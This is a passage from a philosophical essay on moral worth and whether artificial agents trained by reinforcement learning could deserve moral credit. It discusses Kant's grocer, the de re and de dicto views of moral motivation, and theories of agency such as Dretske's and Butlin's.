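# Whether artificial agents can deserve credit for morally worthy actions

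## What moral worth is, and what an artificial agent is

Moral worth is the quality of a right action that makes its agent deserve moral credit for it. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what gives an action this quality, nearly always with humans in mind. Engineers now build systems that choose actions, pursue goals and sometimes do what a decent person would do, which raises the question of whether such systems could deserve credit too. An answer needs to define "credit", "responsible" and "agent", because each word has a weak sense that fits almost any machine and a stronger one that may fit none.

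### Right actions and credit for them

Discussions of moral worth usually start with an example from Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). A tradesman keeps one fixed price for everyone, so that even a child can buy from him without paying too much. He does this because trade is brisk and his own advantage requires a fair price, not out of honesty or fondness for his customers. Later philosophers usually call him a grocer or a shopkeeper.

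People easily confuse three questions about the grocer: whether he acted rightly, whether he deserves moral credit for it, and whether he is a good man on the whole. He acted rightly, since his duty was to charge a fair price and he did. Kant thought he deserved no moral credit for it, and most philosophers since have agreed. We can't tell from the example whether he is a good man on the whole. He may price fairly for profit and still sit up all night with a sick neighbour. Nor would giving honest change on principle make him a good man, since he might still be a tyrant at home. In *Praiseworthiness*, Johnson King (2026) locates people's goodness in what they care about and what they try to do, which includes much more than how they treat their customers.

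Arpaly (2002) separates the rightness of an action from the credit due for it. In *Moral Worth*, she describes two people who give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant urged it. The gifts are equally desirable morally, but the donors do not deserve the same praise. Non-Kantians can accept this too. Arpaly points out that John Stuart Mill, who judged actions by their consequences, thought the motive had nothing to do with the morality of an action, "though much with the worth of the agent". A utilitarian can hold that fair prices are right because they make people better off, and still give the grocer no credit for charging them.

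Arpaly defines the moral worth of an action as the extent to which its agent deserves moral praise or blame for it. An action is praiseworthy if its agent deserves a positive moral response, even if nobody gives one, so an unnoticed kindness is still praiseworthy. Arpaly treats "praiseworthy" and "having positive moral worth" as the same thing. In *The Motives for Moral Credit*, Rozeboom objects that some actions deserve credit but are too mundane for praise, while others earn praise because they are extraordinarily difficult, even though the motive was wrong. He adds that Kant reserved "moral worth" for the narrower class of actions in which people do their duty against their own inclinations. Recent writers mostly use the wider sense, which is the one at issue for machines. Metz (2024) defines it in *Moral worth* as being creditworthy for doing the right thing.

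People praise sunsets as well as agents. Telech, in *Praise*, sets aside the praise we give sunsets as little more than positive evaluation. Praising an agent means giving it credit for something, which implies that the agent is responsible for it. Much of the praise that people now give software may be the kind they give sunsets.

The grocer lacks a connection between what moved him and what made his action right. He is commonly said to do the right thing only by accident, but an action can be accidental in this sense even when the motive behind it reliably produces right actions. Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliable in this way, and she finds the grocer's fair dealing accidental there too. She compares him with someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a superb novel, whose merits as a novel had nothing to do with the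 choice. Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, agrees that even extreme reliability would not earn the grocer credit.

A good motive does not supply that connection by itself. In an example of Singh's, Dora goes to a concert because she wrongly believes the proceeds will go to charity. She has forgotten that she promised a friend to be there, and the promise is what makes going the right thing to do. Her motive reflects well on her, but she deserves no credit for keeping the promise because the promise played no part in her decision to go.

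These cases matter for machines because reliability is the easiest thing for developers to measure. Suppose a system running a shop charged every customer a fair price in a million trials. Its owners would have excellent evidence that it acts rightly in such trials, but much weaker evidence that it deserves credit, since Kant's grocer would pass the same test.

### Causal credit, skill and responsibility

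If a program marks a tumour that a radiologist missed, and the patient survives as a result, the program deserves causal credit, which requires only that it contributed to the outcome. A smoke alarm that wakes a family during a fire deserves credit in the same sense. People, too, can be causally responsible for something without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that she is to blame for it. A young child can also cause things without being a morally responsible agent at all.

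Credit for skill is closer to moral credit, and some philosophers think moral credit is a kind of credit for skill. Horst (2023), in *Moral Worth and Skillful Action*, uses chess to explain this. A player who makes the right move by luck gets no credit for it. Responding to the features that make the move right is not enough either. In Horst's example, Bobby captures a bishop, which happens to be the best move, but he captures bishops whenever he can, even when doing so exposes him to checkmate. He lacks a competent sense of how much a bishop matters compared with everything else. On what Horst calls the skill view, people likewise deserve moral credit for doing the right thing when they respond to the factors that make it right and their response manifests moral skill.

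Horst rejects the skill view, arguing that virtue and skill are different sorts of excellence and that morally creditworthy action manifests virtue. If he is right, a machine could become extremely good at picking out the right action and still have the wrong kind of excellence for moral credit. If the skill view were correct, machines might need fairly little more to earn moral credit. Chess programs already weigh bishops against kings far better than Bobby does, and a system that weighed promises against needs with similar competence would have most of what moral credit requires.

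Responsibility also has two senses, which the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished in the 1990s. In the attributability sense, an action reflects on its agent and supports a moral assessment of that agent. Suppose a dinner guest mocks another guest's stammer because he enjoys watching her squirm. His remark shows something about what he values, so the other guests may judge him cruel, whether or not they act on that judgment. The accountability sense concerns demands and what an agent deserves for meeting or violating them. Suppose a man promises to collect a friend's child from school and goes to the pub instead. The friend may demand an explanation and resent the lack of one. If he had driven through a snowstorm to keep his promise, she would have had reason to be grateful.

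An agent can be responsible in one of these senses and less so in the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson allowed that people should perhaps blame someone less if a wretched upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard for him to learn respect for the standards in question. Such a person's cruelty may still be his own. The reason for blaming him less is fairness, which becomes an issue once people make demands of him and treat him adversely.

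The two senses of responsibility may well apply differently to machines. Attributability seems to require that a system have something like values or concerns that its actions could express. Accountability seems to require that it also be an appropriate target for demands. In his 1962 essay on resentment, P. F. Strawson held that people suspend such demands towards young children and some others, and regard them, at least for a time, as beings to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Engineers regard the systems they build in much the same way. So a machine's action might reflect well on the machine even if nobody owed it gratitude. Moral worth, on Arpaly's account, is closer to attributability, and the Encyclopedia lists her among the "attributionists", for whom the central question is whether an action reflects the agent's own judgments or moral personality.

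### Artificial agents

Many of the systems in question learned their behaviour through reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas defines the agent as whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment as everything outside the agent that it interacts with. This definition of an agent is broad enough to include a program that learns to play noughts and crosses.

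In a simple example, a system controls one figure on a grid of squares on a screen, and another figure is in water in one corner. The state is the position of both figures. The actions are to move one square in any direction, or to pull. The designers write a reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each state or action. Here it assigns 1 when a pull brings the other figure to land and 0 for everything else. At the start of training, the system moves more or less at random. Eventually it happens to pull in the right place and receives a 1, and the training procedure makes the choices that led there more likely next time. Training consists of changing the system's policy, which is what it does in each situation. The grid is a virtual environment, a simulated world in which an artificial agent is trained or tested.

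Most moves in the grid earn nothing, so the system needs some way to tell a useless step from a step towards the water. Value does this work. The value of a state under a given policy is the total reward that the system can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

value = expected (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the policy takes the agent straight to the water. A state in which the next action completes the rescue has a value of 1. The state one step earlier has a value of 0.9, and the state before that has a value of 0.81. Haas illustrates the difference between reward and value with coffee. Only drinking it is rewarding, but grinding the beans has a high value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

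Many systems learn these values by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one. In an example Haas borrows, a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday when asked on Monday, and 60 per cent on Tuesday. She can lower Monday's estimate without waiting for Saturday. In the same way, a system in the grid can correct its estimate for one square using its estimate for the next, long before any rescue happens.

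Systems also differ in how they choose. A model-free system relies on stored values, so it pulls because pulling in this state was rewarded before. A model-based system predicts what each action would bring about and picks the best, as a chess player does when thinking a few moves ahead. The two rescues could look identical from outside, but the difference matters for moral credit. A real rescue is right because of what it does for the person in the water, and a system that chooses by stored values need not represent the effects of its pull.

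Developers train the language models behind today's chatbots and software agents in several stages. They first train a neural network on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. That text contains a lot of moral discussion, including the reasons people give for helping one another. The developers then usually train the network on examples of good answers, and after that apply reinforcement learning. In one version, people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its score becomes the reward. In another, the system works on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass certain tests. Tasks may run for hundreds of steps, in which the system searches files, issues commands and reads the results. The state is then the text so far, the actions are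 the next stretch of text or the next command, and the network implements the policy. Much of this training also takes place in virtual environments. For example, the system may practice handling refunds with an angry customer simulated by a script or another language model, and after release the same network may deal with real customers.

A moral agent is a being that can be morally responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, because it can be wronged but can't wrong anyone. Most adults are both. Whether a machine could be a moral agent without being a moral patient is an open question, and the answer depends partly on whether moral agency requires consciousness. The figure in the grid's water is neither an agent nor a patient. It has no interests, so pulling it out doesn't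 benefit anyone.

An artificial agent might have to meet several conditions to deserve credit, though philosophers disagree about which are necessary. It would need the right motive, whether that means being moved by the facts that make its action right or by the thought that it is right. To have either motive, it must act for reasons and not merely produce the outputs that training favoured. Some philosophers would add good will, which Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder understand as an intrinsic desire for the right or the good, or for part of it, correctly conceptualized. Another possible condition is that the agent's actions have real stakes. Kant held that a good will keeps its full value even when it accomplishes nothing, but a system that has only moved figures around a grid has never had an opportunity to help anyone.

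Other doubts concern what sort of thing the system is and where its goals came from. Perhaps nothing deserves moral credit unless it is conscious, or unless it understands why pain and promises matter. Susan Wolf objected that some theories of human responsibility ignore how people came to have the values they act on. She argued that a traumatic childhood can give reason to doubt whether someone is responsible for the self it produced. The same doubt applies to a trained system, because its designers chose the reward function, and so what training would favour, before the system had acted.

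## Which motives give an action moral worth

Philosophers agree more readily that the grocer deserves no credit than on which motive would have earned him credit. Suppose a driver rightly stops to help an injured cyclist. Some philosophers would give her credit if she stops because he is hurt and she can help him. Others would give her credit only if she stops because it is right to stop. Good people usually have both motives to some extent, so the dispute is about which motive makes them deserve credit.

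### Two conditions

The Latin terms de dicto and de re, from logic, mark the difference. A tourist who wants to see the tallest building in town, whichever that is, wants to see it de dicto, meaning under that description. A tourist who wants to see the old clock tower, which happens to be the tallest building, wants to see the tallest building de re, and may not know how tall it is. Similarly, people with de dicto moral motivation want to do what is right, whatever that is. People with de re moral motivation want to relieve someone's pain or keep a promise, and the pain or the promise is in fact what makes their action right.

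Arpaly, who holds the de re view, thinks people deserve praise for doing the right thing when they do it for the reasons that make it right. Markovits (2010) defends a very similar condition in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. According to Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, her condition is that an action has moral worth exactly when the agent's motivating reasons are the same as the reasons that morally justify it. A motivating reason is a consideration on which someone acts, and a justifying reason is one that counts in favour of the action. If the driver stops because the cyclist is hurt and she can help, her motivating reason is also what justifies stopping. Markovits argues for the condition without assuming any particular theory of which actions are right, but she thinks it has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism, and she counts that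 against utilitarianism.

Both philosophers add that the reason must matter to the agent for its own sake. Isserow (2020), in *Moral Worth: Having It Both Ways*, gives the example of someone who helps a friend in need only to raise her own social standing. She responds to the need, but only as a means to something else. But the agent does not have to know the deepest explanation of why her action is right. Moral theories disagree about what is ultimately valuable, but on any plausible theory the fact that a child will burn to death is a reason to run into the house. Someone who runs in for that reason does not need a moral theory for her action to have moral worth. Markovits even accepts that a person's actions could have moral worth if she had no beliefs at all about what anyone ought to do.

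The de dicto view descends from Kant. On Barbara Herman's reading of him, a moral motive gives the agent an interest in the rightness of his actions, so it is no accident that he acts rightly. In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, Sliwa (2016) argues that this motive has two parts, a concern to do what is right and knowledge that the action is right, which are each necessary and together sufficient for moral worth. Johnson King requires slightly less. On her account, an action has moral worth when someone deliberately does the right thing, so the agent must be trying to do what she believes is right but need not know that it is.

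Kantians also disagree about how large a part duty must play. Recent writers often describe the dutiful person as someone who sets out to do whatever is right. Herman and Marcia Baron give duty a smaller part, as a limit on what a person does for other reasons. According to Isserow, their dutiful agent can act from friendship or kindness if she is committed to doing so only when it is permissible. The driver could then stop because the cyclist is hurt and still act from duty, provided she would have driven on if stopping had been wrong. This brings the two views closer, but the driver still needs some idea of what is permissible and a commitment to staying within it.

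### Huckleberry Finn and the extremist

The best-known example used to support the de re view comes from Mark Twain. Huckleberry Finn, a white boy, travels on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping a slave escape amounts to stealing from the owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, can't find one, and decides to turn him in. When the chance comes, he can't do it, and he concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well stay a bad boy.

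Whether Huck deserves credit depends on why he couldn't turn Jim in. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought him merely soft-hearted, unable to bear seeing a man in chains. Arpaly thinks that Huck's time with Jim has given him the impression that Jim is a person like himself, although he never reflects on it. He even surprises himself by apologizing to Jim, which was unthinkable in a society that treated black men as subhuman. If Huck is reluctant because Jim is a person, he acts for the reason that makes helping right, and Arpaly gives him credit for it. In her view, he does not believe, even deep down, that he is doing right.

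On the de dicto conditions, Huck earns no credit for helping Jim. Sliwa requires him to know that helping is right, and Johnson King requires him to be trying to do right, but he meets neither condition. A de dicto theorist can still admire him. Johnson King argues, in a passage that Tal and Tierney quote, that stronger moral concern makes someone's character more praiseworthy without making her more praiseworthy for acting rightly. Huck would then be a good boy who gets no credit for helping Jim, which is awkward because that help is our main reason for thinking him good.

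Isserow suspects that Huck is too young to act from duty or against it. Arpaly offers an adult case in a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have It Both Ways*. Ted says he isn't a very moral man, since he drinks, gambles and doesn't mind that his brother is gay. But he wants people not to be miserable. When his friend Clarissa is in a crisis, he buys her a drink because he correctly thinks it will help her relax and talk, although he thinks drinking is immoral. Ted cares more about his friend than about what he calls morality, and he acts without great emotion or any collapse of will.

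One could object that Ted doesn't mean morality when he uses the word. Arpaly replies that in that case Kant didn't either. Kant believed that selling one's hair was wrong and that women should obey their husbands, yet nobody concludes that he was writing about something else. Similarly, Newton and Einstein were both talking about gravity, though they had very different beliefs about it. If Ted and his critics meant different things by "morality", they couldn't disagree about whether drinking is wrong.

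Arpaly also gives a counterexample to the claim that de dicto motivation is enough. Ron, a Jewish extremist, thinks that killing people is generally acceptable but that killing Jews is wrong. He very much wants to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Arpaly gives him no credit, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

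Sliwa's knowledge requirement could exclude Ron. His belief that he shouldn't kill Tamara is true, but it rests on a false and repugnant principle, so he probably doesn't know it. Arpaly is willing to suppose that a desire to do right, guided by moral knowledge, would be sufficient for moral worth. She denies that it is necessary, because she thinks Huck's action has moral worth even though he has neither the desire nor the knowledge.

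Moral worth may not require knowledge, even in people who want to act rightly. Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, tests the knowledge requirement with beliefs that are justified but true only by luck, and so are not knowledge. In "Texting the Rabbi", two people text a moral question to a wise rabbi. The rabbi answers one, and a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone happens to give the other the same answer. Only the first person gains knowledge, but Sinhababu argues that the two deserve equal credit when they act on what they were told. This seems right, since neither could have known about the theft and both took the same trouble to find out what to do. A de dicto theorist could respond by requiring justified belief instead of knowledge, which would still exclude Ron if he has no good grounds for his principle.

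### How reliable a good motive must be

Kant describes a sympathetic man who helps people until his own sorrow extinguishes his feeling for them. If he then helps from duty alone, Kant says, his action has genuine moral worth for the first time. Later Kantians have often explained this by saying that his earlier help was right only by luck. He helped because his desire to help was stronger than his selfish desires, and nothing in that desire would have stopped him if helping had been wrong. In Herman's example, a person sees someone struggling with a heavy painting and helps out of kindness, but the person carrying it is an art thief.

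De re theorists reply that a sympathetic action need not be right by luck. If the man helps a neighbour because she is in difficulty, and her difficulty is what makes helping right, then, as Markovits argues, it is no coincidence that his motive leads to the right action. The same desire would lead him astray if he met an art thief who needed help, but in that situation different facts determine what he should do. A desire to do right also leads people astray if their moral beliefs are false. Ron, for example, wouldn't kill Tamara, but he would see nothing wrong in killing her if she weren't Jewish.

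Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that morally worthy actions are not accidentally right, but Rozeboom points out that this can mean at least five things. It may mean that the agent would also have done right in similar circumstances with the same motives. It may mean that she acted from an intention to do right, that she did right intentionally, or that the action's rightness was among her reasons. Or it may mean only that her reasons were relevant to its rightness. Huck did not intend to do right, so his action is accidentally right if that intention is required, but not if relevant reasons are enough. Rozeboom concludes that requiring non-accidental rightness places no further constraint on theories of motive, because the best theory will determine which meaning matters.

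Only the requirement about similar circumstances is directly about reliability, and it is hard to say how similar they must be. Markovits imagines a fanatical dog-lover who saves a drowning stranger but would have ignored him if his dog had been there. She thinks the rescue has moral worth because, on this occasion, he acts for the reasons that make it right. What he would have done with his dog present is relevant to his character rather than to the worth of the rescue. Markovits (2012), in *Saints, heroes, sages, and villains*, adds that her account of moral worth leaves out several other ways people deserve moral admiration, so the dog-lover can earn credit for the rescue without being a particularly good man.

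A Kantian might answer that the dog-lover did the right thing only because he had left the dog at home. But a reliability requirement strict enough to exclude him would probably exclude most people, because most would fail to help if something they cared about more were at stake. A parent who would abandon a drowning stranger to save her own child still deserves credit for pulling the stranger out when her child is safe. A requirement loose enough to include her might also include the dog-lover. The Kantian could say that the parent's exception is justified and the dog-lover's is not, but then the verdict depends on what each of them cares about rather than how often they would help.

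For Arpaly, reliability is only evidence of what someone cares about. Steve, a teacher in one of her examples, hasn't missed a class in twenty-six years. This reflects well on him if he keeps coming because he is devoted to his students. It reflects much less well on him if he has a blind work ethic that would have made him just as punctual if he managed children in an unsafe fireworks factory. Good people can also be unreliable in small things. Arpaly thinks a corrupt lawyer may be more likely to return a borrowed book on time than an activist who has given her life to global justice.

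Reliability is not sufficient for moral worth, since even a perfectly reliable grocer would earn no credit, and the dog-lover case is some evidence that moral worth requires very little of it. In *One Desire Too Many*, Nathan Howard also resists the use of accident against the de re view, arguing that it gives no reason to think that a desire for rightness as such is part of virtue. He suggests that some worries about accidental rightness rest on a position in another dispute, about whether the right action depends on the facts or on the agent's perspective on them. If Herman's helper had no way of telling that the man with the painting was a thief, for example, some philosophers would say that helping him was right given the helper's perspective.

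### Whether both motives can earn credit

Because both motives seem admirable, Isserow proposes a pluralist view. As far as motives are concerned, she holds that an action has moral worth if and only if its agent acts because it is right or because of the considerations that explain why it is right. She adds that neither motive is better in itself. Her harder task is to defend the first, de dicto motive, which many philosophers have come to distrust.

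Much of the distrust of the motive to do what is right comes from a case by Bernard Williams. A man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning saves his wife, but only after concluding that morality permits it. Most wives would hope that their husband would save them without first considering whether it was permitted. Michael Smith thought that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children, and he called caring only about doing what is right a fetish.

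Isserow thinks this objection relies on a poor picture of conscience, which she names after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience in the Disney film. Following conscience would be blind if conscience were just a stock of rules about good and bad acts. A mature conscience, as she describes it, also involves recognizing other people's claims on us, questioning our own feelings and being ready to revise our moral views. People who act from duty in this sense usually know roughly why the action is right, even when that knowledge doesn't move them. In one of her examples, Meryl is tempted to have an affair during a bad patch in her marriage. She knows it would devastate her husband, but she is currently too apathetic to be moved by that. She stays faithful because she wants to do the right thing.

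Isserow invents Schmuck Finn to answer a possible objection that we praise Meryl only because she normally cares about her husband's feelings. Schmuck lacks that kind of concern. He grew up like Huck but has read some moral philosophy, and the arguments have convinced him that slavery and racism are wrong. He still despises people of other races and can't help feeling superior to them. He helps Jim escape only because he believes it is right, and he has to struggle against his hatred to do it. Isserow thinks he deserves praise for questioning and resisting his inclinations, although she wouldn't call him a good person.

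The case is persuasive. Schmuck does something difficult for Jim's benefit when most people around him would turn Jim in, and he does it because he has thought about what he owes Jim. A de re theorist could say that Schmuck must care about Jim's freedom at least a little, or he would never have accepted the arguments. But people can accept an argument without caring about its subject, and Isserow stipulates that Schmuck's belief in the value of Jim's freedom doesn't motivate him.

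Arpaly argues that we have to choose between two motives for acting well, which she illustrates with two imaginary people. Diana de Dicto acts well because she wants to do what is right. Deirdre de Re acts well because she cares about people's wellbeing, their freedom and the other things that make actions right. As long as their moral beliefs are true, they are hard to tell apart. Then a clever teacher convinces both of them that morality requires something they had rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it. Deirdre still refuses, and may say that in that case she doesn't want to be moral. Arpaly thinks a perfectly good person would have to respond in one of these two ways.

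Pluralists can accept that the two motives sometimes conflict, since honesty and kindness do too. So Arpaly adds an argument about blame, starting from Kant's remark that a good will shines like a jewel even when it achieves nothing. On her view, if a motive is good enough to earn credit for right actions, people who act on it and do wrong through an honest mistake are not to blame. An honest mistake is one that does not come from self-deception, wishful thinking or culpable neglect. So if wanting to do right earns credit, people who do wrong in the honest belief that it is right are not to blame.

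Arpaly compares moral mistakes with factual ones. If Eve gives Sasha poison, honestly believing that it is vitamins, she isn't to blame. If she gives him vitamins, believing that they are poison, she deserves no esteem for the good they do him, even if she has no wish to poison him and simply enjoys watching him swallow purple pills. Factual mistakes can therefore remove esteem as well as blame, and Arpaly thinks that moral mistakes must work the same way if they excuse anyone at all. In that case Huck deserves no esteem, because he believes that he is doing wrong. A consistent theory therefore can't credit both de dicto and de re motivation, because crediting the first means denying Huck credit and crediting the second means granting it.

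The comparison with Eve is the weakest part of this argument. Eve can't be giving Sasha the pill for the sake of his health if she thinks it is poison, so her mistake leaves her without a good motive. Huck mistakenly thinks that helping Jim is wrong, but he still has a good motive, since he helps Jim because Jim is a person. A pluralist can say that this difference in motive is why Huck earns esteem and Eve doesn't. The difference may also explain how moral ignorance could excuse people from blame without ever depriving them of esteem, which Arpaly would find strange.

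Pluralists still have to address sincere wrongdoers, such as a Nazi who honestly believes that his crimes are his duty. Arpaly argues that he is excused if de dicto motivation earns credit, and that he is to blame if de re motivation does. Isserow doubts that there are many such people, since slaveholders, for example, arguably had excellent evidence that slavery was wrong. Arpaly agrees that many Nazis reached their beliefs through anger, pride or fear, but she thinks that some terrible moral errors are honest, because people can live long lives without hearing anyone question what they were taught as children. She adds that students make honest mistakes in calculus, so anyone who thinks that nobody makes them in ethics has the burden of proof.

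Isserow's main defence is that compassion can mislead people too. A father who can't bear to see his daughter frightened might skip her vaccination and gradually persuade himself that she should never be hurt, even for her own good. Nobody concludes from this that love can't give an action moral worth. Arpaly can reply that compassion alone earns only partial credit. Suppose she cheers up a miserable student by telling him truthfully that someone liked his work, but would have said so even if it were false. She deserves some credit for her benevolence, but not full credit, because she doesn't respect his autonomy enough. People with the right balance of benevolence, respect for autonomy and fairness would not do anything blameworthy from those motives.

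A concern for rightness may then seem to be one more motive that could contribute to an action's moral worth. Arpaly imagines someone whose motivation is 40 per cent benevolence, 20 per cent respect for autonomy, 20 per cent fairness and 20 per cent concern for whatever she takes morality to be. Arpaly calls the last part a wild card, because it could become a concern for racial purity if the person came to believe that morality required it. If the person would be to blame for what she did as a result, her original motives don't earn full credit. If her false belief would excuse her, then by the comparison with Eve, Huck loses his claim to esteem because of his own false belief. The argument about partial credit therefore depends on the same comparison as before, and a pluralist who has already rejected that comparison can reject this argument too.

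Tal and Tierney argue for a mixed view by considering wrong actions. They claim that how much blame someone deserves can depend both on her attitude to the features that make the action wrong and on her attitude to wrongness itself. Because they think praise and blame are largely symmetrical, they conclude that both kinds of motive can affect moral worth. This is weaker than Isserow's claim, because a motive can affect how much credit an action deserves without being enough to earn credit alone. Overall, the case for letting either motive count seems a little stronger than the case for excluding one, because Schmuck and Huck both seem to deserve credit and the argument that we must choose between them relies on a doubtful comparison.

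### How much credit

Arpaly adds that, other things being equal, agents who act for the right reasons deserve more praise the stronger the moral concern that led them to act. By moral concern she means concern for what is in fact morally relevant, not for what the agent takes morality to be. She treats this concern as a form of desire.

Arpaly compares three people who give to charity. One cares so much about others that she would go on giving through a severe depression. Another gives as long as she has no serious troubles of her own. The third gives because a charity happens to call on a Sunday morning and her credit card is within reach of the bed. All three act for moral reasons, but the first deserves the most praise and the third very little. Kant would have said that the first two act from different motives, duty and inclination. Arpaly thinks they may have the same motive in different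 strengths, just as two people may both go to the gym for their health although one cares about it more.

Arpaly compares Huck with Joseph Goebbels, whose diaries record frequent attacks of what he called weakness of will, in which he felt compassion for the victims of the Nazi regime. He suppressed them fairly easily. Arpaly asks us to suppose that one evening, when he was too tired to resist, he let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Like Huck, he would have acted against his own principles and, we may suppose, for the same reasons. But he would deserve almost no praise, because his compassion won only when he was exhausted, whereas Huck doesn't need to be tired to help Jim.

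How much a person cares about something can differ from how strongly she feels it. A thirsty person may feel her desire for a drink much more intensely than her concern for her friends, although she cares far more about her friends. Arpaly suggests three fallible signs of how much someone cares. Concern affects a person's emotions, so someone who cares about morality feels guilt at her own wrongs and anger at atrocities. It affects what she notices, as a bird-lover notices a bird on a roof that others miss. It also affects how much it takes to stop her. By this last measure, the dog-lover's concern for the stranger is real but shallow, so Arpaly can give him some credit, but not much.

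Effort can mislead us about how much someone cares. Someone who forces himself to help while grieving shows how much he cares, but someone who has to force himself even on his best days may care very little. The two can look the same from outside, and Arpaly thinks Kant's examples encourage people to confuse them.

Markovits measures moral worth by how far the agent's reasons match the reasons that justify the action. Suppose a man ought to visit his aunt in hospital both because she is lonely and because he promised. If he has forgotten his promise and goes only because she is lonely, he acts on one of the two reasons that justify the visit and earns part of the credit. For Arpaly, his credit would also depend on how strongly he was motivated, so he would earn less if a football match could easily have kept him at home.

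Isserow warns against assuming that an action deserves the most praise when someone does it both because it is right and for the reasons that make it right. Suppose you can get to an important job interview only if a friend lends you the fare. A friend who sees what it means to you and lends you the money at once does something admirable. If he also had to work out first whether the loan was morally appropriate, the gesture would lose some of its warmth. Similarly, a Schmuck with warmer feelings would no longer deserve praise for overcoming his hatred, although he might deserve it for something else.

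### What each view requires of an artificial agent

Suppose a monitoring system detects that an old man who lives alone has fallen and can't get up. It calls an ambulance, which is the right thing to do. The de re and de dicto views set different conditions for the system to deserve credit.

On the de re view, the system must call because the man is hurt and an ambulance can help him. Facts such as pain and need must guide what it does. It needs no concept of rightness, and if Markovits is right that an agent can do without normative beliefs altogether, it doesn't even need to believe that it ought to call. The condition is still demanding, because the man's injury must matter to the system for its own sake. A system that called only to spare its operator a fine would be in the grocer's position. A system that called after every loud thud, without representing anyone as hurt, would also fail,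 since a thud doesn't make it right to call an ambulance.

The de dicto view requires the system to have the concept of rightness, to judge that calling is right and to call because of that judgment. On Sliwa's version, it must also know that calling is right. A program that has learned only to move figures around a grid has no such concept. Language models are better candidates because they can apply words like "right" and "wrong" to new cases. But if a model called the ambulance and then wrote that this had been the right thing to do, it would satisfy the condition only if it had called because it judged that calling was right. A model that had learned that only the injuries of paying subscribers matter, and called because this man was a subscriber, would resemble Ron even if it sincerely aimed to do right.

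On Herman and Baron's version, duty could check the system's other goals. The system would go about its ordinary tasks but abandon any plan it judged impermissible. To earn credit on this view, it would have to do so because it was committed to acting permissibly, not because training had penalized certain outputs. Isserow would also want more than obedience to a list of rules. Her conscientious agent recognizes that other people have claims on it and can ask whether its own rules are correct.

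Moral argument could more easily correct or corrupt a de dicto system, like Diana, than one like Deirdre. Suppose a user convinces the monitoring system that morality requires leaving old people where they fall. A system like Diana would stop calling ambulances, while one like Deirdre would go on calling them. Now suppose the system has been calling ambulances for fully competent people who had refused them, and someone correctly explains that this is wrong. The system like Diana would stop, but the one like Deirdre would stop only if it already cared about people's right to refuse, or came to care about it.

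If Isserow is right, a machine could earn credit in either way, and the de re way looks easier for a simple one. She wants a theory of moral worth that can recognize the achievements of children, who may be too immature to act from duty but can still help someone out of concern. A simple machine might be in a similar position if it could have concern at all. Rozeboom would require more than sensitivity to reasons, because he thinks moral credit depends on attitudes such as respect and care for the individuals involved. Care, as he describes it, includes anxiety about threats to another person's welfare and distress when that person fares badly. On his view, a system that reliably responded to the fact of the man's injury but had no attitude towards the man himself would not earn credit.

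A machine that qualified for credit might still deserve very little praise. If the monitoring system stopped calling ambulances as soon as its operator offered a small reward for fewer calls, its concern would be as shallow as that of the woman who gives because her credit card is near the bed. To deserve even a little praise, the machine would have to act for reasons. Arpaly considers a version of the story in which Huck spares Jim because of some primitive mechanism, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes. She would give Huck no credit, because he would not be acting for reasons.

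## Whether systems trained by reward act for reasons

A trained machine may act for reasons even though some mechanism produces everything it does. Human brains are presumably mechanisms too, and people act for reasons. Whether a machine does so depends on whether its mechanism gives it goals and whether it does things because of facts that favour doing them. The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks reinforcement learning can produce systems that meet both conditions, at least in a modest sense.

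### How training could give a system goals

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory that action is behaviour governed by thought. On this theory, a system's output is an action if the system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings, and it learns to produce the output when in that state partly because the state correlates with the feature. Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet while exploring and finds it tasty. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state. The state now causes pecking because it indicates red pellets, and Dretske would say that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it.

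A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with low temperature and switches on the heating. But the manufacturer made this connection and the thermostat learned nothing, so on Dretske's view it does not act. Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning when evolution or a designer could produce the same one. Butlin suggests that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew, but largely grants Dretske's point.

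He objects that Dretske's theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into a thousand categories. Its engineers trained it by supervised learning, in which they showed it labelled pictures and the training procedure adjusted the network to make the correct label for each more likely. Some pattern of activity in the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training preserved the link between that pattern and the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Like a heart, it has a function but is not an agent.

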